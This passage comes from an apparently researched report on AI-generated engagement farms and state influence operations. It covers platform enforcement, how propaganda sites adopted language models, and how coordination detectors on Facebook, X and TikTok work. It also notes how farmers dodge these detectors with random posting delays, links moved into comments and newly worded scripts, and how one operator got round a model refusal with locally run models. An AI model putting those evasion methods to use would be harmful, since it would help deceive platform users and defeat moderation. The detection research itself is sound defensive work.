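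The study also found no consistent relationship between the number of false ratings a page received and its penalties. A single page could collect as many as 30 false ratings during one payout contract. Meta sometimes appeared to suspend a page from one payout program but not another. The company has since merged several programs into Content Monetization, which may have fixed this problem, but the study couldn't determine whether a restriction now covers every way of earning money.

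Many of the payments in the study predate Meta's 2025 rules, and the pages had broken rules on false information rather than on copying. The results are evidence of weak enforcement in general, so they don't contradict Meta's figures on impersonation. A direct test of the originality rules would track how long accounts stay in the payout program, comparing those that repeatedly copy posts with those that generate them with AI. What to Fix's archive could supply the payment data.

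What to Fix's *EU* (2026) concerns 11 accounts that appeared to have links to pro-Russian influence actors sanctioned by the European Union. The organization repeatedly notified Meta about the accounts from June 2025, but four still showed public signs of access to monetization on July 20, 2026. Those signs don't prove that Meta sent money, but Meta had been checking for a year and should have been able to settle the question for 11 accounts.

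Meta could make lost accounts harder to replace by applying penalties to the people it pays. Under its existing rules, an account may lose monetization because of a violation by a connected entity, including a financial account. A farmer can buy another Facebook account cheaply but still needs somewhere to receive the payouts. If the income from ten pages goes to the same bank account, Meta can connect the pages no matter how different their posts are. What to Fix recommends extending penalties to an operator's other known accounts and blocking new payout accounts.

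*Facebook ramps up TikTok battle by letting creators monetize their Stories* (Morris, 2025) describes Content Monetization as a way for Facebook to lure creators from TikTok. Strict checks before the first payment would keep out more farms, but they would also delay payments to the creators Facebook is trying to recruit.

### Wrongful bans and the 13% claim

Stricter enforcement can also harm creators who did nothing wrong. YouTube has had complaints from "faceless" channels, whose human creators narrate videos without appearing in them. Some say YouTube's recommendations now favor hosts who appear on camera, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). YouTube was also testing a survey that asked viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale, and critics questioned its accuracy. A viewer may mistake a human-made slideshow for AI, and a farm can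 generate a presenter to make its videos look more personal.

At Meta, users also complain about losing whole accounts. In March 2026, the company flagged Camille Hanson's Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. Hanson and her husband used the accounts to run an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts this case from a New York Times investigation and adds that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for explanations of bans and human review of appeals. The signatures are evidence of widespread concern, but they don't show how many bans were wrong.

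In another case, hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Engagement farms and scammers also use stolen accounts, so a platform can correctly detect abuse and still punish the wrong person. Rodney sent identity documents and contacted Meta employees, but recovered the accounts only after the Times intervened.

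Meta replied that its new AI moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. It also said its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times raised. If so, those cases can't show that the newer systems are worse, although they show that the appeals process failed to correct serious errors.

In November, employees told the Guardian about other problems. They said that the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that some teams have only half to two-thirds of their former staff (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta repeated the 13% figure to the Guardian and specified that it was an average from its latest tests. An average could hide worse performance in some languages or on some kinds of violation. The employees see individual failures rather than the overall error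 rate, so both accounts could be accurate.

The figure also leaves out how many decisions the systems make. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, and the AI makes 87. If Meta uses the AI for 1,200 decisions in the time people would have made 1,000, the total rises to about 104. Increasing the number of decisions by more than about 15% would cancel out the improvement.

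The 13% also does not separate wrongful bans from violations that the systems missed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* first included worldwide data on enforcement precision, which is more useful here because it measures how often a removal was correct. But even high precision leaves many errors on platforms where people post hundreds of billions of items in a quarter. If Meta removed 0.1% of 200 billion posts and got 5% of those removals wrong (both percentages are invented), it would wrongly remove ten million posts. A farm that loses one of its many accounts can buy another, but a business like the Hansons' may be unable to replace an audience it spent years building.

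## Influence operations that adopted language models

Studies of commercial farms rarely compare what a farm posted before and after it adopted AI. Influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, are better documented. Researchers tracked one operation as it adopted AI, and Meta and OpenAI publish more detail about propaganda networks than about ordinary spam. These cases offer evidence on whether AI increases output and whether the extra output reaches an audience.

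### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly looked like an American news site, but its journalists were invented and it belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of its articles came from other outlets and served to make the site look genuine. Among them the operators planted more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated the yacht story on social media.

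The BBC and Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023. By then the researchers had downloaded nearly all of its posts, so the operators had no chance to react or delete the evidence first. The study covers 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, about 94 a day.

The researchers dated the adoption of AI to September 20, 2023. Until then the site had copied stories word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT, sometimes replacing the outlet's name with its own. From September 20, searches for phrases from its articles found no matches, although the articles still contained the facts, quotations and pictures from stories other outlets had published the same day. One article from that day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Together, the notice and the change in wording make the date far more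 reliable than an estimate from detection software.

Other DC Weekly articles included the model's notes about its instructions, such as an instruction to be cynical about the US government and NATO. Musser had assumed that most propagandists would have a person review every draft. The site's operators either skipped this step or did it carelessly.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that drop as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase.

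AI may not explain the whole increase. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the operation may have changed at the same time, and the two slow months are consistent with a reorganization. Copying a story also takes less work than rewriting it, so the increase can't have come from saving writers' time. AI could have helped at other stages. Some articles included the model's score for the source story and an explanation of the story's importance, so the operators were probably also using AI to choose stories. If they also began to fetch and post stories automatically that September, ordinary software could account for much of the increase.

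A wider choice of sources may have helped too. The old method worked only with outlets that already had the slant the operators wanted. With a language model, they could add that slant to a Fox News story or translate a Russian one, and after the switch most stories came from Fox News and Russian state media.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates what share of an article belongs to each group. They then calculated each article's entropy,

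H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article on a single topic has an entropy of zero, and the figure rises as the article spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it rose whether the model used 4 topics, 48 or any number they tried in between.

The increase in average entropy shows that individual articles mixed more topics, which doesn't necessarily mean that the site as a whole covered more of them. A site that published one article purely about crime and another purely about inflation would have an average entropy of zero, even though it covered two topics.

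A second test scored how well statements such as "The text mentions guns" fit each article. Between June and October 2023, the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and the score for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. The score for international news rose from 0.70 to 0.83, while the score for American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The Hamas attack on Israel in October changed the news everywhere, but the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The operators may have intended the change in topics, or it may have resulted from taking more stories from Fox News.

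To test persuasiveness, the researchers randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. They surveyed 880 American adults, who read articles from one period and rated how much they agreed with each article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Both sets substantially increased agreement. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Readers of both sets found the site about equally credible.

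The older articles were copied from partisan and state media, so the AI versions compared well with text written for the same purpose. Still, a test with ten articles per period could miss a modest difference. Participants were also paid to read the articles, whereas a real site has to attract readers. The study has no visitor figures, so it doesn't show whether publishing 2.4 times as many articles attracted more visitors. The yacht story reached a large audience, but it was one of the carefully crafted stories that the bulk-produced articles were meant to support.

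The operation continued after it was exposed, and within months several similar sites with AI-written articles appeared under the names of other American cities. At the text price used earlier for generated websites, 94 articles would cost about 11 cents today, so a replacement site is easy to fill, but finding readers for it is harder.

### How the networks Meta removed used AI

Meta's March 2026 report describes a Pakistani network that used AI for nearly every part of its work. Meta attributes the network to the public relations wing of Pakistan's military. Its operators posed as journalists and activists from the province of Balochistan and praised the central government. They used AI tools to identify people to target, and language models to write posts, comments and web articles in several languages, including English and Urdu. They also generated videos of invented journalists conducting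 interviews, which would otherwise have required actors and a film crew. They used stolen photographs of real people as profile pictures.

The network had only 45 accounts and Pages and spent about $3,000 on ads. Around 64,000 accounts followed its Pages and 5,000 followed its Instagram accounts. Meta doesn't say how many of these followers came through the ads or were already following before the operators began using AI, so the figures can't show what AI contributed.

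A Russian network described in the same report targeted Angola, Ghana, Kenya, South Africa and other countries in sub-Saharan Africa. It posed as local news outlets and used AI for logos, profile photos, ads and some of its propaganda. But it mostly promoted genuine articles and channels that already criticized the West or favored Russia. An operator that can find such material needs AI mainly to disguise who is promoting it. The network's 66 accounts and Pages had about 30,000 followers, and it spent $7,000 on ads.

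According to Meta's August 2026 report, the near-universal use of AI in influence networks was a recent change. The summaries of two of the nine main cases don't mention AI, so it may have played only a small part in those cases.

Meta describes three changes. Operators now use AI to create entire fake personas, with photos, videos and biographies that match. They also connect models to software that produces and distributes content with little human work. Video generation has spread from state-backed groups to companies that run influence campaigns for clients.

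One such company in Israel had 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. It used an AI company's API to write comments automatically, each suited to the post it appeared under. The comments made its main accounts look popular, which was meant to get the platform to show them to more people. The operators called the method "Mother-Child." This was a commercial use of LLM-varied content, and the firm could offer the same service to a shop or a musician as easily as to a political client. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, although some of these may have been the network's own bots.

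Varied text doesn't help an operator who is careless elsewhere. A network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write unique articles for its fake news sites, but one group of its accounts promoted them with identical posts in quick succession. Copied text is an older giveaway, and these posts led Meta to suspect that a script was running the accounts.

Meta concludes that detection based on behavior still works, because it found these networks through behavioral signs, technical signs and connections between accounts. The networks it missed might contradict this. Some investigations also started with tips from other companies. One tip led Meta to the Pakistani network, and OpenAI alerted it to a Russian one. An AI company can read the prompts an operator sends to its model, but Meta can't read them if the operator uses someone else's model.

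Operators can avoid that risk by running a model themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead anyway. The reports also described the use of locally run models in such work. This fits Musser's forecast that monitoring would do little once operators had an alternative.

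### Thousands of comments and few reactions

OpenAI's reports sometimes describe both what an influence operation posted and the response it got. The clearest commercial case is High Five, an operation covered in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI linked it to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. The operators used ChatGPT to analyze posts about Philippine politics, suggest themes for replies and write large batches of comments on each theme, usually of ten words or fewer. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted these comments under videos on five channels that the operation also ran. Other accounts commented on mainstream news reports on Facebook.

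The operation posted at least several thousand comments. None of those OpenAI found had ten or more replies, likes or shares, and most had none. On Facebook, the operation aimed to flood the discussion, but its several hundred comments on one news report were part of a thread of about 23,000. The TikTok channels had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers each, and their videos had anywhere from under 100 to over a million views. OpenAI warns that fake activity may have inflated these figures. Even if all the views were real, the wide range suggests that posting comments didn't reliably make a video popular.

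A Chinese operation called Sneer Review had higher engagement figures, but they are just as hard to interpret. Its two TikTok videos together had about 25,000 likes. One, which made false accusations against a Pakistani activist, showed 199 comments. OpenAI found that the operation had generated 220 comments on the subject, so most of the apparent audience response was the operation's own output. A researcher who counted those comments as engagement would wrongly conclude that AI had increased the operation's reach as well as its output.

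OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a network linked to the Russian media group Rybar that used ChatGPT to write batches of short posts, which different accounts then published. Some posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts. The operators may have saved the best posts for the popular accounts, but a gap this large between posts from the same model is hard to explain by quality alone.

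In 2024, Michigan Public quoted Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, as saying that operators without a credible way to distribute their content would struggle. Models have improved greatly since, but some recent campaigns have had the same trouble. The Chinese-linked accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for posts, and also for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. The campaign tried to stir up opposition to American data centers but, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*, achieved basically nothing.

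OpenAI rates impact on a scale from 1 to 6, and put High Five in Category 2. The first Category 5 operation it disrupted was Dark Clark, a Russian campaign in Latin America that it exposed in October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Dark Clark relied much less on generated posts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior. They ran a fake research center and employed local people who apparently didn't know who they were working for. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), those employees produced much of the center's material themselves, although the operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents. An Iranian operation exposed at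 the same time placed almost 100 articles in news outlets under false bylines. Both operations used the audiences and credibility of real people and publications, which a new account can't create for itself.

The table lists each operation's output and audience. Meta doesn't publish the number of posts, so for its cases the table gives the number of accounts and Pages, a rough measure of size.

| Operation | Output or size | Audience |
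|---|---|---|
| DC Weekly | 2.4 times as many articles a day after adopting AI | Not measured |
| High Five | Thousands of comments | Fewer than ten replies, likes or shares on any comment found |
| Sneer Review | 220 comments about one activist | About 25,000 likes on two TikTok videos, some probably fake |
| Pakistani military network | 45 accounts and Pages | 64,000 Page followers; 5,000 on Instagram |
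| Russian network in Africa | 66 accounts and Pages | 30,000 Page followers |
| Israeli commercial network | 1,263 accounts and Pages | 32,500 Page followers; 248,000 on Instagram |
| Iranian network aimed at Americans | 304 accounts and Pages | 41,000 Instagram followers, but negligible genuine engagement |
| Burke Institute, Russia | 24 accounts and Pages | 200 Page followers; 200 on Instagram |

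The Iranian network in the March report shows that follower counts can be a poor measure of real engagement. The network invented a political scientist, a women's rights activist and a cartoonist, gave each several AI-generated photos, and used a larger group of accounts to like and share their posts. Real users hardly responded. Meta also removed the network early, which may help explain its small audience and those of some other operations.

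### What carries over to farms run for profit

Commercial farms use many of the same methods. Like DC Weekly, the ad-funded websites described earlier translate and reword other outlets' stories. Meta reported in December 2025 that profit-seeking networks, mostly in Asia, were using sensational AI-generated news for traffic arbitrage. These networks follow current politics closely, so their posts can look like propaganda even if the operators only want ad revenue.

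Both kinds of operator also need accounts with a history. One Chinese operation in OpenAI's 2025 report had an X account with 17,000 followers. OpenAI thinks the account was probably stolen, because it dated from 2014, had previously used a different name and hadn't posted for years. In the August report, a network run from France and Spain on behalf of Russian individuals appeared to have bought some of its profiles from account farms. Like the gift-card network, it attracted followers with harmless-looking material, in this case patriotic ads that avoided politics, before moving on to political content.

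Influence operations have different finances from engagement farms. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how ChatGPT accounts promoted the Burke Institute, a fake Russian think tank that claimed to measure countries' actual independence. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that researchers listed as affiliated with the institute said they were not. According to Meta, the network spent about $6,400 on ads and had about 400 followers, or $16 per follower. At the payout rate used earlier, $0.10 per thousand views, an engagement farm would need 160,000 views from each follower to recover that spending.

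The Russian network in Africa spent about 23 cents per follower and the Pakistani one about 5 cents per Page follower, which would take 2,300 and 470 views per follower to recover. These figures are crude because some ads may have aimed to spread a message rather than win followers, and some followers may have come without ads. An engagement farm might recover the smaller sums from a loyal audience, but not $16, whereas a state can treat the whole amount as the cost of a campaign.

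States can also keep paying for a campaign that barely works, whereas an engagement farm with no views would run out of money or try something else. Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, produces large numbers of ads that Meta says it usually blocks before anyone sees them. The campaign stopped for a month in early 2026, then returned with the same method.

Like engagement farmers, for-hire operators want a profit, but their money comes from a client rather than from views. High Five's operators used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and statistical reports on their own campaign. Such a firm can profit from thousands of comments that nobody answers, as long as the client is satisfied with the numbers. Generative AI suits this business particularly well because it makes it easier to produce both the comments, which may be worthless to the client, and the report that presents them as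 a success.

Some criminals can afford ads too, because each victim pays so much. OpenAI describes Date Bait, a scam probably run from Cambodia that bought social media ads for a fake dating service in Indonesia. When men responded, an AI chatbot posing as a receptionist sent them to Telegram, where workers and automated messages pressured them into larger and larger payments. The scammers' records suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI couldn't verify this. The chatbot reduced the work of talking to victims, but people still handled much of the conversation, and the ads seem to have been a key source of victims.

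Farms that depend on creator payouts have an advantage over these propagandists because they can post about anything. FutureRiderUS could drop Gaza within hours, but an operator assigned to damage Ukraine's reputation has to keep posting about Ukraine even when few people are interested. Judging by the small audiences of political networks may therefore underestimate what the same tools can do for a farm that is free to post whatever gets views.

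## How coordination detectors work, with TikTok as the example

When a farm can post about anything, researchers can't find it by searching for a topic, so they look for accounts that behave alike. An unexpected similarity, such as sharing the same obscure links or posting at the same times, is a coordination signal. In *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, a survey of 125 papers, Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) found that most methods turn these signals into a similarity network, a graph whose nodes are accounts and whose edges measure how alike the accounts' behavior is.

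### From posts to a network

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard version of the method, which assumes that ordinary users act more or less independently. An investigator guesses how a campaign might reveal itself and picks a corresponding trace, such as the links, hashtags, wording or timing of an account's posts. The investigator also excludes accounts with very few traces, because otherwise two strangers who happened to post the same single link would look identical.

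The next step represents each account as a list of numbers, one for each trace. Plain counts would give too much weight to popular material, since thousands of unconnected people share the same big news story. A weighting scheme called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this. In a common version, the weight of trace t for account a is

w(a,t) = f(a,t) × log(N/n(t))

where f(a,t) is how often the account used the trace, N is the number of accounts and n(t) is how many of them used it. A link that every account posted has a weight of zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

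Cosine similarity then compares two accounts:

cos(a,b) = Σ w(a,t)w(b,t) / (√Σ w(a,t)² × √Σ w(b,t)²)

The sums run over all traces. The result is 1 if both accounts use the same traces in the same proportions, and 0 if they have none in common. The division keeps accounts from looking similar to everyone just because they post a lot.

Suppose that, of 1,000 accounts, 500 posted links to one news story, 100 to one recipe and 10 to one casino page. With base-10 logarithms, the three links have weights of 0.3, 1 and 2. Account A posted the news story and the casino page, B posted the casino page and the recipe, and C posted the news story and the recipe. Each pair of accounts has exactly one link in common.

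| Pair | Link in common | Similarity from plain counts | Similarity after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Casino page | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| B and C | Recipe | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| A and C | News story | 0.50 | 0.04 |

For A and B, the top of the fraction is 2 × 2 = 4 and the bottom is √(0.3² + 2²) × √(2² + 1²), or about 4.52, so their similarity is about 0.88. If the investigator keeps only similarities above 0.8, only the tie between A and B remains. With real data, many ties remain, so the investigator looks for clusters among them and reads what the accounts posted.

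The cutoff matters a great deal. Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5% of ties in two cases and the strongest 1% in another. A percentage cutoff always keeps some ties, even in data without a campaign. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so if every pair had some similarity, the top 0.5% would contain about 2,500 ties. Mannocci and colleagues note that researchers usually choose cutoffs arbitrarily and that the field lacks null models, which would show how much similarity to expect from independent users. Pacheco and colleagues proposed shuffling the traces among accounts many times and keeping only ties too strong to be explained by chance, but left this for later work.

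### Pictures, hashtags and the clock

Pacheco and colleagues looked for different traces of coordination on Twitter, now X. They reduced each picture in posts about the Hong Kong protests to a summary of its colors, so that slightly cropped or brightened copies could still match. This exposed three clusters with 315 accounts. Like copy detection, this method would produce fewer matches if accounts posted newly generated pictures.

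They also anticipated that a campaign could use a language model such as GPT-2 to paraphrase its messages. The paraphrases would probably keep the same hashtags, they wrote, because the campaign would still want to reach the same people. They therefore looked for accounts that posted the same hashtags in the same order on the same day around the 2018 US midterm elections, and found 1,809.

The largest group on one day had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that sent President Trump a tweet whenever someone died from gun violence. The detector correctly found that the accounts acted together, but many could have belonged to real supporters of gun control who had allowed the app to post for them.

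An investigator who compares posting times has to decide what counts as simultaneous. Pacheco and colleagues used half-hour intervals to look for accounts that promoted cryptocurrencies together. With fixed intervals, posts at 12:01 and 12:29 match, but posts at 11:59 and 12:01 don't. Overlapping intervals solve this but take more computing. The studies in the survey used intervals from one second to 11 days. Short intervals suit scripted accounts, while detecting people who respond to one another requires longer ones.

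### The same link within a short time

Detectors of coordinated link sharing combine two traces, the link and the time it was posted. In *It Takes a Village to Manipulate the Media*, Giglietto, Righetti and colleagues (2020) used this method on Facebook pages, groups and public profiles that shared Italian political news before the 2018 and 2019 elections, looking for accounts that repeatedly posted the same links almost simultaneously.

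The researchers estimated the time limit from the data. They selected the 10% of links with the shortest gap between the first and second share, measured how long each took to reach half of its total shares, and used the median as the limit. To count as coordinated, accounts had to share links within this limit more than four times in the 2018 data, or more than three times in the 2019 data.

The strength of repetition as evidence of coordination depends on how many chances the pages had to match. Suppose two independent pages that share the same story have a one in 20 chance of doing so within the limit. If they share five stories, the chance that all five fall within the limit is one in 3.2 million. If they share 100 stories, five will fall within it on average. A fixed minimum number of matches can therefore flag two busy pages that just follow the same news.

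The method found 24 networks with 82 members in 2018 and 92 networks with 606 members in 2019. In 2018, 39% of coordinated shares linked to websites on lists of unreliable sources, compared with 5% of other shares. In 2019 the figures were almost equal, at 4.9% and 4.5%, so coordination was no longer a good sign that a story came from such a source.

Some of the networks presented themselves as entertainment pages. The less openly political a network was, the more it concentrated its links on a few websites. This pattern would fit traffic arbitrage, but it doesn't show who earned money from the visits.

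A later alert system built on this work did find commercial material. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Visual Framing in Social Media* reports that the system identified 2,126 new accounts between October 2023 and August 2024, and describes a network that used engagement bait about casinos. The system depended on CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that no longer exists and that DiResta and Goldstein also used.

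Farmers can easily avoid this kind of detector. Giglietto, Terenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting to Mitigation Efforts*, followed a profit-driven network that began moving its links into the first comment of clickbait posts in March 2020. The AI image Pages later did the same. A detector that checks only the posts would miss these links.

A farmer can also add a random delay before each post. *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025) calls timing "trivially easy to change" and relies on regular statistical patterns in how quickly and how often pages share links. The researchers tested this approach on 11.2 million link posts from 16,169 popular pages. A delay of a few minutes would hide simultaneous posting, but if all the pages in a farm draw their delays from the same program, their posting rhythms may still be unusually similar.

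### Comparing meaning

If a farm posts no links or hashtags, an investigator can compare the texts themselves. Exact matching fails when each post is worded differently, so researchers measure semantic similarity, or closeness in meaning. A model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Researchers can then compare two embeddings with the same cosine formula.

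Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the caption "This is my first cake, please rate it" becomes (0.9, 0.1), and "I've never baked before, how did I do?" becomes (0.8, 0.2). Their similarity is 0.99, although they share hardly any words. If a post about interest rates becomes (0.1, 0.9), its similarity to the first caption is 0.22.

Comparing embeddings can therefore show that two differently worded posts carry the same message. But two unconnected people's posts about baking their first cake will also get a high similarity score. Tests on Telegram, described below, measure how well this comparison works against deliberate rewording.

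### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts belong to a campaign. A detector finds 80 of them but also flags 99 ordinary accounts. Its recall, the share of campaign accounts it finds, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of ordinary accounts it flags, is 1% (99 of 9,900). Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign, is 45% (80 of 179), so more than half of the flagged accounts are ordinary despite the low false-positive rate.

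These figures depend on the cutoff, since a stricter one usually reduces both false accusations and the number of campaign accounts found. ROC-AUC measures how well the detector ranks accounts without a chosen cutoff. It is the chance that a random campaign account scores higher than a random ordinary one. Suppose two campaign accounts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary accounts score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The campaign account scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a campaign account and an ordinary one, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

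Unlike ROC-AUC, precision depends on how common campaign accounts are. If they are rare, a detector can rank accounts very well and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags.

### Seven signals on TikTok

Researchers developed most of these methods on Twitter, where users share links and repost one another's messages. On TikTok, people mostly post videos and rarely share links, and the main feed recommends videos from strangers. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2026) adapted such methods for TikTok and applied them to about 1.35 million videos by 362,000 users. The videos dated from August to October 2024 and contained hashtags or keywords about the US presidential election.

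The researchers built a separate network for each of seven traces:

- the same hashtags in the same order
- posts within the same short interval, typically a few minutes
- links to the same website
- responses to the same users through Duet or Stitch, TikTok features that combine a user's video with someone else's
- video replies to the same users
- similar speech
- similar video

For speech, the researchers transcribed each video with OpenAI's Whisper and compared embeddings of the transcripts. They linked two accounts only if, at least twice, the accounts had posted videos in the same second and the transcript embeddings had a similarity of 1. For video, they used the same timing and repetition rule but required a similarity above 0.9.

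These rules are much stricter than one that only requires users to post in the same time interval. On average, the data contain one video every six seconds, or about 50 every five minutes, so unrelated users will often post in the same interval. Two users would hardly ever upload the same speech in the same second by accident, let alone twice. But a farmer could evade both rules by waiting a few seconds between uploads.

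### How the researchers pruned the network

Luceri and colleagues then removed the less suspicious accounts, using a measure called eigenvector centrality. An account has a high score if it closely resembles many accounts that also have high scores. The score x of account i satisfies

λx(i) = Σ s(i,j)x(j)

where s(i,j) is the similarity between accounts i and j, the sum runs over all the other accounts, and λ is the largest number for which such a set of scores exists. For the hashtag and website networks, the researchers kept accounts at or above the 98th percentile. For posting times, they first removed all ties below the 99.5th percentile of similarity and then kept the most central accounts.

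This kind of pruning favors large groups. In a group of 68 accounts that all match perfectly, each account has 67 full-strength ties. If the same network contained a separate group of 16 such accounts, the larger group would dominate the calculation and the smaller one would score at or near zero. A detector could miss a small farm because a bigger campaign was active in the same month.

### What the clusters contained

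The researchers concealed the candidates' names, so the table calls them X and Y.

| Signal | Month | Accounts | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtag order | August | 68 | Videos supporting X, many with synthetic voices |
| Hashtag order | September | 68 others | Political clips beside unrelated footage |
| Hashtag order | October | 19 | Posts with X's name and a changing number |
| Same website | September | 33 | Promotion of a film about Y |
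| Same speech | August | 102 | Videos from accounts named after Y |
| Same speech | September | 42 | Motivational messages in a voice resembling X's |
| Same video | August | 67 | Videos from accounts named after Y |

The August hashtag cluster had several other signs of central control. All the usernames began with the candidate's name, and every video had the same watermark. The accounts posted one after another, less than five minutes apart. Sometimes they combined the same pictures with slightly different audio, or the same audio with different pictures, but they kept the hashtags in the same order. This supports the expectation from 2020 that a campaign might vary its message but forget to vary its hashtags.

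Videos in the September cluster showed political material, typically from a debate, on the left half of the screen and something unrelated, such as chocolate-making, on the right. The split screen may have been meant to disguise copied video. It could also have been meant to hold viewers' attention, which would be useful even if TikTok had no copy detection.

Posting times revealed accounts that seemed to be after money. One cluster advertised merchandise for both parties, while another copied the videos and profile of a popular stock-market account. Others asked for donations for families in Gaza, often after a few seconds of funny or satisfying footage. These accounts used the same hashtags and descriptions, swapped usernames and sometimes gave the same PayPal links. Genuine families might copy a successful appeal, but copying wouldn't explain why supposedly separate families used the same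 payment link. In October, the speech network also included spam for a gaming app.

These commercial accounts appear in the study only because they used election terms to find an audience. The dataset leaves out farms that posted about cakes or rescued animals without mentioning politics, so it can't show how common engagement farming was on TikTok.

Duets, stitches and video replies revealed no convincing campaigns. People on TikTok often respond to the same popular video or argue with the same opponents, so similar behavior is normal. Comments were no more useful, since many users wrote similar comments because they were responding to the same trending videos.

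### Synthetic voices

More than a third of the videos in the August hashtag cluster had synthetic voiceovers. The researchers converted their audio into spectrograms, which show how the strength of each frequency changes over time, and grouped the similar ones. This produced nine groups, each with its own type of artificial voice. The operators may have used several voices to make the accounts look less alike, as Luceri and colleagues suggest, or just tried out different tools.

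The September speech cluster went further and seemed to imitate the candidate. Each video began with a photo of X, then showed landscapes or other unrelated pictures while a voice like the candidate's gave motivational advice. The researchers compared 426 of these clips with 3,268 verified recordings, using a model that turns the characteristics of a voice into an embedding. The embeddings of the two sets were clearly separated, although a few clips may have been genuine. Background music or different recording quality could also explain the separation, but two people who listened to the clips labeled most of them fake and gave the same label to 421 of the 426.

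Synthetic speech lets an engagement farmer make narrated videos without appearing in them or hiring a speaker. It didn't hide this network, because the accounts used the same words. A language model could write a different script for each video at almost no extra cost, and the rule that required perfect similarity would then find nothing.

### How far to trust the TikTok clusters

Luceri and colleagues had no list of known coordinated accounts to compare with their results, so they inspected the clusters by hand for further similarities in usernames, profiles and videos. Two people independently labeled features such as whether a username referred to a candidate or whether a split-screen video was a real Duet, and they agreed perfectly on these features. Their agreement makes the descriptions reliable, but it doesn't show who was behind the accounts.

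The researchers also randomly deleted 10% of the videos to imitate gaps in TikTok's data. Depending on the signal, the method still flagged between 91% and 98.5% of the accounts it had flagged before. The results are therefore stable, but this test doesn't show whether they are correct.

The best evidence of coordination is the combination of signs. Fans could choose similar names and repost the same clips, but they would be unlikely to upload them repeatedly in the same second. TikTok may have reached a similar conclusion about some accounts, since every account in the October hashtag cluster and in the networks promoting the film had disappeared by the time of the study. Many accounts in other clusters were still active.

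Different signals mostly exposed different accounts, even among those promoting candidate Y. The researchers think this is because the campaign divided its work among several groups. If so, a detector that uses only one signal would miss most of the campaign. Strict cutoffs could also explain the low overlap, because an account that narrowly fails one test may pass another.

### Following links between platforms

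A web address stays the same wherever someone posts it, so it can connect accounts on platforms with different formats. In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024) used shared links to compare accounts on X, Facebook and Telegram in May and June 2024, before the same US election. They included only accounts that had shared at least ten different links, discarded very common and very rare links, and applied the TF-IDF and cosine formulas. If a farm promoted the same dozen obscure pages through an X account and a Telegram channel, the two would have a high similarity score even if neither mentioned the other.

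The researchers chose cutoffs for similarity and centrality using density, the number of ties in a group divided by the number possible. Ten accounts can have 45 ties, so a group of ten with 36 ties has a density of 0.8. They raised the cutoffs until the density of the loosest remaining group jumped. On Telegram, for instance, it rose from 0.18 to 0.87. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but a tight-knit community can also be dense.

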